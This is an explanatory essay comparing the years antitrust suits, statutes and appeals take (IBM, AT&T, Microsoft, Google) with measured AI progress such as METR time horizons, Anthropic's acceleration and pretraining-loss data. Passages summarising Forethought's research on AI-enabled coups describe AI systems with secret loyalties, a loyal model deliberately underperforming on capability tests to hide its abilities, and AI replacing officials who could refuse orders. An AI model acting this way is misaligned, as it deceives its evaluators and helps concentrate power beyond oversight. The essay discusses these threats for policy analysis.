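# How long antitrust cases, laws and court rulings take compared with the pace of AI progress

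## What is compared, and what it means for an outcome to be settled

Antitrust suits, new statutes and court rulings are a democracy's main legal means of limiting the power of large companies and public officials, and they usually take years. Artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing faster, and by some measures its capabilities now double every few months. Some researchers think sufficiently advanced AI could give one company or a few officials more power than anyone holds today. If that happened, could courts, regulators and legislatures respond in time to make a difference?

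A *legal check* is any antitrust action, statute, regulator's order or court ruling that can limit what a powerful company or official does. Comparing the pace of legal checks with that of AI progress requires knowing how long each stage of a check takes and what it would mean for a check to come too late.

### The stages of a legal check

An antitrust case begins when an authority learns of conduct that might break the law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department share antitrust enforcement. An FTC enforcement guide lists merger filings, letters from consumers or businesses, inquiries from Congress and press articles as things that can prompt an FTC investigation. All of these come from outside the agency.

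Investigators then collect evidence. They can subpoena documents and testimony, and a company that objects can ask the Commission to limit or cancel the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the agency must ask a federal court to enforce it. Investigations are generally not public at this stage (FTC memo, 2025), so rivals and voters may not know that one is under way.

Some cases end there with a consent order, in which the company agrees to stop the disputed practice without admitting it broke the law. Otherwise the agency files a complaint, and a trial or a trial-like hearing follows. If the agency wins, the court issues a *liability ruling*, a finding that the company broke the law. The *remedy* is what the court then orders, such as a change of conduct or a breakup. A judge can hold separate proceedings to decide the remedy, as happened in the government's case over Google's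 search business. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025), a briefing from the research arm of the US Congress, dates the complaint to October 2020, the liability ruling to August 2024 and the remedies decision to September 2025.

Even then, the company may not have to change anything yet. An FTC order generally binds 60 days after the agency serves it, unless the Commission or a court puts it on hold. But an order to sell off assets, the remedy that would do most to undo a concentration of power, becomes final only once all judicial review has ended.

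In the European Union, the European Commission investigates and decides cases itself. Its factsheet *Competition* (2021) sets out the steps in cases against dominant companies. Officials first define the market and ask whether the company dominates it, which they consider unlikely if its market share is under 40 per cent. If they find evidence of abuse, they may send the company a statement of objections. The company can read the non-confidential file, reply in writing and ask for an oral hearing. A committee of national authorities reviews the draft decision, and meets again if the draft includes a fine, before the commissioners adopt it. The company can appeal to the General Court and then, on questions of law only, to the Court of Justice. The process is quicker if the company offers commitments, which the Commission can make binding without proving a breach. This depends on the company's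 cooperation, and a company that expects to be far ahead of everyone within a year has less reason than most to cooperate.

In Congress, a bill typically goes from introduction to committee, then to the floor and possibly to the president, but the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) cautions that the process is rarely predictable and that many bills do not follow this sequence. A law does not always apply as soon as it passes. Federal provisions take effect on enactment unless the text sets another date, according to the Service's *Understanding Federal Legislation*. State legislators may start a law at once if they think it urgent, or delay it for months or years so that agencies and businesses can prepare, as MultiState's *2026 State Effective Dates* explains.

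Once a law applies, an agency still has to find and prove a violation, which repeats much of the sequence of investigation, hearing and appeal. Agencies can also write rules under existing statutes, within limits. For example, before the FTC starts on a rule against an unfair or deceptive practice, it must have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent. That requirement makes sense for consumer fraud but would be a poor fit for a seizure of power, which only has to happen once.

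The losing side can appeal almost any of these decisions. It files a notice, both sides submit written arguments, and three judges decide. In more than 80 per cent of federal appeals, they decide from the written briefs alone, according to a U.S. Courts guide for journalists. Writing the opinion can take a few weeks or several months, according to the Judicial Learning Center, an educational site on the federal courts. The judges may uphold the ruling, reverse it, or send the case back to the trial court for further work. The side that loses the appeal can then ask the full appeals court for a rehearing and petition the Supreme Court, which does not have to take the case, as U.S. Courts' *Appeals* explains.

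Appeal judges take no new evidence and hear no witnesses; they work from the record of the trial court or agency. This matters particularly for AI, because they decide the case on the earlier facts even if the products and the companies' relative positions have changed since the trial.

### When a check comes in time

The *response time* of a legal check is the time from the event that calls for it to the day the check changes behaviour. It starts with the *detection lag*, the time before anyone outside the company knows there is something to act on, and continues through the legal process and then compliance. A ruling that a company has appealed and need not yet obey does not end the response time.

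A *settled outcome* is a distribution of power that no later law or ruling could in practice reverse. A legal check works only if detection, legal process and compliance together finish before the outcome is settled. Write D for the detection lag, P for the legal process, C for the time to comply, and S for the time from the original event until the outcome is settled. The condition is then

D + P + C < S

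Suppose a company automates most of its AI research in January, outsiders find out in July, and by the following January no rival could ever catch up. D is six months and S is twelve, which leaves six months for everything else. A four-year legal process would end three and a half years too late. Cutting it to two years would be a major achievement for any court system, but the check would still fail by a year and a half.

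Detection could be a particular problem with AI, because a company can use a system internally before anybody outside has seen it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, reported that companies already used new models in-house for months before releasing them, and that no rule at the time required them to disclose publicly what those models could do. A few months' delay matters less while progress is steady, but it could conceal an enormous gap between a company's internal models and its public ones if AI systems start to speed up AI research.

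Some legal tools change the order of the steps. An *interim order* is a temporary order that stops or requires conduct while a court or agency is still deciding the full case, so compliance comes before the final ruling. The FTC can ask a federal court for one to hold up a merger until the agency has examined it. Merger notification goes further, because companies planning a large enough deal must tell both US agencies in advance and wait, and a request for more documents extends the wait. This removes the detection lag and shifts the burden of delay from the public to the company. But the duty to notify covers only acquisitions, so it doesn't apply when a company pulls ahead by training better models in-house.

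S is also the hardest of the four quantities to measure. Court records give the exact date of a complaint, but nobody can say in advance exactly when a lead will become permanent, and people may disagree about the date for years afterwards.

### Three ways an outcome becomes settled

An outcome could become settled through a market lead that rivals cannot close, control over the bodies that would act as a check, or force. Different legal checks apply to each.

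*A market lead.* Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that frontier AI has many features of a natural monopoly, because the upfront costs are huge and each additional customer costs little to serve. They worry more about a feedback loop, in which the first company whose AI can do AI research might improve its models much faster than its competitors. It could then use the lead to buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on the others or even sabotage them.

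Antitrust law exists to deal with market power, so it has the most to offer here, but it has a serious gap. According to the European Commission factsheet, dominance is not in itself illegal, and a dominant company may compete on the merits like any other. American courts draw a similar line. The Congressional Research Service reports that the judge in the Google search case refused to order the sale of the Chrome browser partly because lawful conduct, such as good search quality and steady innovation, had played an important part in maintaining Google's monopoly. A company that got ahead by automating its own research could make the same argument, probably with more force.

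A market lead alone is the least final of the three. As long as the state functions, a legislature can pass a new law, and a court can order a breakup even many years late. The lead is settled only when no law or court order would restore competition, for example because rivals have fallen so far behind that access to the leader's data would not help them.

Every legal check needs a judge or regulator willing to rule and officials willing to carry out the ruling, and leaders could weaken both. Forethought describes a hypothetical case in which a popular president installs AI systems throughout the executive branch, tells them to put presidential directives first, and replaces the staff who might have objected. Some officials resign in protest, and the courts, under pressure, allow it. In a subtler version, a company's technology is so far ahead that only the company has the expertise to vet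 it.

Antitrust law does little to constrain a president. The checks that do apply are constitutional lawsuits, emergency court orders, and statutes on how officials may use AI. These must take effect while the courts are still independent and officials still obey their rulings, so S is the time until either condition fails.

*Force.* Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so controlling a fraction of an army's autonomous weapons might be enough to seize power. Once a coup has succeeded, a court order against it has no practical effect. If the response time were counted from the visible event, S might be only days, too short for any ordinary legal process.

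The law can still provide a check earlier, through rules on how armed forces buy and command AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that militaries buy AI systems from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of them to stage a coup. They say such safeguards must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully assist with a coup, which means adopting them before anyone has done anything wrong. Legislatures can act on a forecast that AI is approaching that capability, but courts are much less able to because they mostly wait for a dispute. Antitrust has only an indirect role, because it is harder for one AI developer to gain overwhelming military or hacking capabilities when there are several comparable developers.

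The same study names three risk factors for coups of this kind. Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to them alone, removing the people who can now refuse orders. Someone, most likely an executive at a leading AI company, could build secret loyalties into AI systems, which would pass them on to later systems, including some used by the military. And a few people could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. These factors reinforce one another. They also lengthen the detection lag, because a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities. The argument concerns systems far more capable than those of April 2025, and the first two factors also require governments or armies to deploy them widely. The study acknowledges broad disagreement about whether and when AI will surpass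 human experts, and argues that countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work on them starts early.

### Takeoff and its speed

How large S could be depends heavily on *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *Takeoff speed* is how long that period lasts, from decades at the slow end to months or less at the fast end, though usage varies. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Nick Bostrom's philosophy book *Superintelligence* defines a slow takeoff as one that takes decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. AI Impacts also says the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

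In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that takeoff would be slow because someone will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI before anyone builds the real thing, and the worse version would already transform the world. By his definition, which can be checked against economic statistics, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The four years must end before the one-year doubling begins, since otherwise any economy that doubled in a year would meet the definition.

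Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year. According to Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), output that doubles in one year grows about 30 times faster than today's, and technology advancing at 30 times its present rate would bring a century's worth of inventions within a few years. So "slow" in Christiano's sense is extremely fast by historical standards, and much of it would count as moderate in Bostrom's scheme. The Google search case also took about four years to get from complaint to liability ruling.

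A worked example in the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows where the line between slow and fast takeoff lies. It assumes that AI substitutes perfectly for human labour, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and it holds human output at 1. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from almost nothing to 1, and the total from about 1 to 2, so this case falls almost exactly on Christiano's line. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only 0.5. The total has then grown by just half over the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast. If people and AI produce more together than the sum of what each produces alone, weaker AI raises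 output earlier and the takeoff is slower. In the same discussion a commenter, evidently Christiano himself, raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent, nearly all of it in cases close to the line.

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes another measure Davidson has used, the time from AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. It tracks what AI can do, while Christiano's tracks what the economy produces, and the difference could be large for legal checks. A company could gain a decisive lead in AI research, or a government agency in hacking, well before either showed up in figures for world output. Legislators who waited for those figures to change might start the legal process after the outcome was settled.

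## How fast AI capability is growing

Economic statistics could show a takeoff too late to help a court or legislature, so researchers also measure AI models directly. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's latest estimate of the *doubling time*, how long the best models' horizon takes to double, is about 3.6 months.

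Two other kinds of evidence that appeared in November and December 2026 suggest that progress has sped up since late 2025, but by very different amounts. One is METR's assessment of how fast models were improving inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The other is the records OpenAI and Anthropic published of how well their models predict text.

### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure how long tasks take people, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years' experience, to complete self-contained tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable human times. An AI model attempts every task six times, and software scores the results. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating, according to METR's *Task-Completion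 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Next, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which slopes from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. If t is the time a task takes a person and h is the model's time horizon, the fitted odds of success are

odds = (h / t)^β

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the odds are even, which is the 50 per cent point. If β were 1, a model with a four-hour horizon would have an 80 per cent chance on a one-hour task and a 20 per cent chance on a sixteen-hour one. METR also reports the point where the curve crosses 80 per cent, which is always shorter.

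A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models usually finish several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour work, because many people could divide them up. The long tasks METR has in mind are more like debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

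### Doubling times since 2019

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it revised its estimates after expanding its task set from 170 to 228 and more than doubling the number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or longer. The long-run doubling time remained 196 days, but the revised trend for recent models was faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

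| METR estimate | Doubling time | Growth in horizon over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Models from 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Models since 2023, January 2026 revision | 131 days | 7 times |
| Models since 2024, January 2026 revision | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | about 110 days (3.6 months) | 10 times |

Progress since 2023 has clearly been faster than the long-run trend, but it is much harder to tell from time horizons alone whether it sped up again during 2026. The doubling time is usually said to have fallen from seven months to four and then to 3.6, but these estimates depend on the starting date and the choice of tasks. The January revision had already found a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, which is shorter than November's 3.6 months. METR thinks its new tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty. The new tasks lowered the estimated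 horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, which made the trend between them steeper. As a rough check, the best horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted data not yet used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration by April 2026. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

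Time horizon estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans more than three and a half doublings, or about a year of progress at the current rate. Long tasks are scarce, and METR had measured how long humans take on only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January set. By May it was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks, which is one reason the November update needed harder ones.

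Forecasts based on these readings can change a lot. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. After the Opus 4.6 result, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative. The 27 hours METR reported in November is close to her original forecast, although it was measured on different tasks.

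The doubling time holds up better when others reanalyse the data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A large systematic error in the human times could put the horizons themselves off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by a little over four months. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, their times would understate how long those tasks take, and the doubling time could change.

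### Acceleration inside Anthropic

Time horizons mostly describe publicly available models. To learn about progress before release, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and METR accepted no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. Staff interviewed some fifteen employees and reviewed test scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, AI use and forecasts for a future model. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that they didn't have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to the company's internal systems.

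On 5 November METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

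Other ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

The result depends heavily on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the internal models' scores rule out a single jump at Claude Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, an interpretation that the public models alone would allow. A regulator who relied on public releases would therefore have had weaker evidence, and had it later.

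METR's rough guess was that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. But companies also use computing power to run experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this changes the answer. His model takes software progress to be proportional to

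(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles research labour and compute stays the same, the pace of progress rises by only 46 per cent. If a company also doubles its research compute to keep the extra labour busy, the pace doubles. Tadepalli expects companies to do this, and once he counts the extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. If he is right, outsiders may have more warning, because a large increase in computing power is harder to hide than a better algorithm.

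In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR says that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not be conclusive either.

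Speeding up research breaks no law, but the episode gives some idea of how long it could take to detect a violation. The faster growth began around October 2025, and the independent estimate came 13 months later, after Anthropic had agreed to give METR access. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before that estimate, in the document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators the unredacted evidence without relying on the company's goodwill.

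### Evidence from pretraining loss

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts text after the first stage, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token (a word or part of a word) in a long text, then averages the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. Researchers also call this average log-perplexity.

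On 22 November 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published figures for how well its models predict the next token, going back to GPT-3.5, which it released in 2022. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the data would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing it. On this measure, where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Across those three models, the typical chance given to the correct next token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then to 47.

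Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. The data cover 13 models and come from a test on OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about two years and nine months at the old rate and less than five months at the new rate.

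The sevenfold figure does not mean that capability is growing seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet within that period, METR's revised estimates of the horizon rose sixtyfold, from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 to more than three and a half hours for GPT-5. Most of the gains in those years came from the second stage of training, which loss does not measure. Part of the recent drop in loss may also be a measurement artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is one, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is small, though Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the drop.

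Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), finds loss useful in research for forecasting how strong a model will be, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on AI development on it. He also writes that better algorithms have driven recent gains more than extra computing power has. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a law that applied only to models above that threshold would have missed them.

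OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend, but broader indices of capability did not. METR offered a possible explanation on 5 December, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises. METR suggested that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text while they work on a problem, so a large improvement in prediction may not bring an equal improvement in test scores. For now, the AECI estimate of about two seems a better guide to the recent change in overall capability than the factor of seven.

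### What the measures leave out

Most of these tests use tasks with answers that software can check. Developers have made rapid gains on such tasks because reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success, which coding and mathematics provide. Choosing a research direction provides no such signal, since it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. METR's November update therefore included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are also improving on work that is hard to score, but a company would need them to be good at it to automate its whole research process.

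METR's human times also come from people who are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day. An employee who knows the project would often be faster, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can take over 27 hours of an experienced engineer's work. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that in October OpenAI's agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. This was up from 23 per cent in March, but it implies a horizon of only a few hours on real work.

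Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that at the 80 per cent success level, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work and METR's tasks both had a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would put real work about a year and a half behind. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. This objection is more serious than noise in the human completion times, since it suggests that the relevant doubling time may be longer than METR's. A longer doubling time would give legal checks more time, though perhaps still less than a long antitrust case needs.

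Doubling a model's time horizon also does not double its power. Going from one hour to two might change little for a company whose engineers can easily split their work into one-hour pieces. A later doubling might let a model run a whole research project without help, which could have an enormous effect on the company's lead. Nobody can reliably convert hours on METR's tasks into market share, military strength or political influence. Loss is similarly hard to translate into abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked after OpenAI's publication that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

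### How far followers trail the leader

An outcome stays undecided longer if rivals are close behind. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the easiest rivals to measure. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

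A lag that stays the same in months becomes a larger gap in ability if the doubling time shortens. If a follower trails the leader by L months and time horizons double every T months, the leader's time horizon is 2^(L/T) times the follower's. With a lag of three months and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the leader's horizon is about 1.8 times as long. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months with the same lag, it would be about 3.2 times as long.

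These lags are also measured from the leader's public models, so a follower three months behind the best public model is further behind the best internal one. The leading companies have far more computing power too. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's post on the Anthropic assessment, thinks they can do much more than outsiders even with the same model, because they can run it at a far larger scale.

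The lead could also grow. If the leader starts improving twice as fast and a follower three months behind does not, then after a year the leader will have made two years of progress at the old pace, and the follower will be 15 months behind. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic makes this plausible, but the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together leaves it unclear how much of the difference is real. If AI speeds up research at every company by a similar amount, the lag in months may hardly grow.

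## The older monopoly cases: IBM, AT&amp;T and Microsoft

Between 1969 and 1998 the US Justice Department sued IBM, AT&T and Microsoft under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which makes it illegal to gain or keep a monopoly by anticompetitive means. The department sought a breakup in all three cases but got one only from AT&T, nine years after it sued.

| Stage | IBM | AT&T | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
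| Complaint | 17 January 1969 | 20 November 1974 | 18 May 1998 |
| Start of trial | 19 May 1975 | 15 January 1981 | 19 October 1998 |
| Liability ruling | None | None | 3 April 2000 |
| End of the case in the trial court | Government dropped it, 8 January 1982 | Settlement announced 8 January 1982, approved that August | Breakup order in June 2000, reversed; settlement approved in November 2002 |
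| Remedy in force | Never | 1 January 1984 | November 2002 |
| Complaint to remedy | No remedy in 13 years | 9 years 1 month | 4 years 6 months |

### IBM and AT&T

The government sued IBM on the last business day of Lyndon Johnson's presidency. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum on the 1969 Case* (1995), the suit alleged that since 1961 IBM had protected its monopoly of general-purpose computers by including software in the price of the hardware, selling some machines at very low profit to keep rivals out, and announcing products it was unlikely to deliver on time. Pretrial work took more than six years, and little happened in the first half of that period, Feder (1982) reported in the New York Times article *End of Action on I.B.M. Follows Erosion of its Dominant Position*. The trial took another six years. Both sides added to the delay, the government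 by seeking more evidence and IBM by trying to have the judge, David Edelstein, removed for bias.

In June 1981 William Baxter, the Reagan administration's new antitrust chief, began to review the IBM case, and seven months later he dropped it as "without merit". The Second Circuit's *In Re International Business Machines Corporation* (1982) records his reasons. Baxter thought that a victory at trial would probably not survive an appeal, and that proving liability would not guarantee a suitable remedy. He accepted that IBM still had a very large market share, but he thought IBM had gained it lawfully and that the evidence of unlawful practices was weak. Judge Edelstein never ruled on these questions. By the time Baxter dropped the case, Japanese manufacturers and American makers of compatible equipment had eroded IBM's dominance. A junior government lawyer told Feder that a case with so many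 antitrust chiefs was bound to get one who disagreed with it.

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, had already been through one long case. The government sued in January 1949 to make it sell Western Electric, its equipment manufacturer. They settled seven years later without a sale, and AT&T agreed to stay out of new businesses such as computers and to license its patents. Officials were collecting documents for another case by December 1973, when Business Week reported on their subpoenas, and they filed it in November 1974. According to a list of the case papers in the Online Archive of California, the judge stopped the exchange of evidence in February 1975 so that the parties could argue about whether his court had jurisdiction. The exchange did not begin in earnest until September 1978.

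The case then moved faster under a new judge, Harold Greene. After the government had presented its evidence, AT&T asked him to dismiss the case. According to *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, a history from the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, Greene refused on 11 September 1981. He wrote that the evidence so far showed that AT&T had broken the law in several ways and that the company now had to rebut it. The ruling did not decide liability, but AT&T's executives thought they would probably lose, and they settled within four months. AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, kept Western Electric, and won release from the 1956 ban on selling computers.

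The AT&T settlement took two years to carry out, even though both sides wanted it. Judge Greene spent seven months reviewing it under the Tunney Act, which requires a court to check that an antitrust settlement is in the public interest. AT&T then had to divide its staff, equipment and debts among the new companies. An AI company might be quicker to break up because it has fewer buildings and wires, but someone would still have to decide who gets the models, researchers and computing contracts.

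### Microsoft

The FTC began investigating Microsoft in 1991 but brought no case after two years. The Justice Department then sued in July 1994 and settled. In 1997 the department accused Microsoft of breaking that settlement by combining its Internet Explorer browser with the Windows operating system. It lost that argument on appeal in June 1998, but by then it had already filed a much broader case.

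The government argued that Microsoft saw Netscape's Navigator, then the leading browser, as a threat to Windows. Navigator ran on many operating systems, so if developers wrote programs for the browser instead of for Windows, customers would have less reason to buy Windows. Microsoft responded by building Internet Explorer into Windows, restricting what PC makers could change, and making deals with internet providers that kept Navigator out of the main distribution channels.

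Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson put the Microsoft case on a fast track. He opened the trial five months after the complaint, limited each side to 12 witnesses plus two for rebuttal, and took their main testimony in writing. The trial lasted 76 days. He published his findings of fact in November 1999 and then sent the parties to mediation, which failed after nearly four months. He issued his liability ruling in April 2000, and in June he ordered Microsoft to split into an operating systems company and an applications company. He put the order on hold until the appeal was over.

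The case moved too slowly to save Netscape. The company began giving its browser away in January 1998, and in November, a month into the trial, it agreed to sell itself to the internet provider AOL. Explorer overtook Navigator while the case was in court and had more than 90 per cent of users by 2002. AOL sued Microsoft for damages, settled for $750 million in May 2003, and disbanded Netscape's browser team that July, a year before the last appeal in the government's case. Netscape had published its code in 1998, and the Mozilla project used it to build the Firefox browser, which was released in November 2004.

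On 28 June 2001, in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), seven D.C. Circuit judges unanimously upheld the central finding that Microsoft had used unlawful means to maintain its monopoly in operating systems for PCs with Intel-compatible chips. They rejected Microsoft's argument that courts should measure monopoly power differently in fast-changing industries. They also did not accept that the law protects only established rivals, and refused to let monopolists "squash nascent, albeit unproven, competitors at will", in a passage quoted in eWeek's *Microsofts Collateral Damage*. That principle could be important in AI, where a leader's most dangerous rival may be a small company with few customers.

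The appeal judges threw out the charge that Microsoft had tried to monopolise browsers, because the government had not properly defined a browser market. Jackson had treated tying Explorer to Windows as automatically illegal, but the appeal judges wanted a court to weigh the benefits of combining the two products against the harm.

The appeals court threw out the order to break up Microsoft for reasons that had little to do with whether a breakup was a good idea. Judge Jackson had adopted the government's plan almost unchanged nine weeks after finding Microsoft liable, without holding a hearing on the disputed facts about remedies or adequately explaining his choice. A few more months of hearings would have removed one of the main grounds for reversal. The appeals court had also overturned part of the liability ruling behind the order. It sent the case to another judge because Jackson's secret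 interviews with journalists and public insults of Microsoft's executives made him appear biased.

The court called the three years from complaint to appeal decision "hardly problematic", because that was fast for such a large case. It was more troubled that six years had passed since the first disputed conduct, and it warned that products and markets could change so much in that time that no remedy would fit. If the time horizon of the best AI models kept doubling every 3.6 months, METR's current estimate, it would double ten times in three years, a roughly thousandfold increase.

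A breakup remained possible, but in September 2001 the Bush administration said it would no longer seek one. It settled with Microsoft that November, and Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly approved the settlement a year later. Microsoft had to let PC makers install rival browsers and media players, make them the default and hide the icons of Microsoft's versions. It could not punish PC makers for doing so, and had to offer the 20 largest the same licence terms. It also had to publish the technical interfaces that its own browser and similar programs used to work with Windows, and to license the protocols Windows PCs used to communicate with servers. Three technical experts monitored compliance. Microsoft could keep Internet Explorer's code in Windows. Massachusetts, which had wanted tougher terms, appealed, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the settlement on 30 June 2004.

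The settlement took effect more than seven years after the first disputed conduct. It gave later competitors some protection, but it could not revive Netscape.

### The Expediting Act

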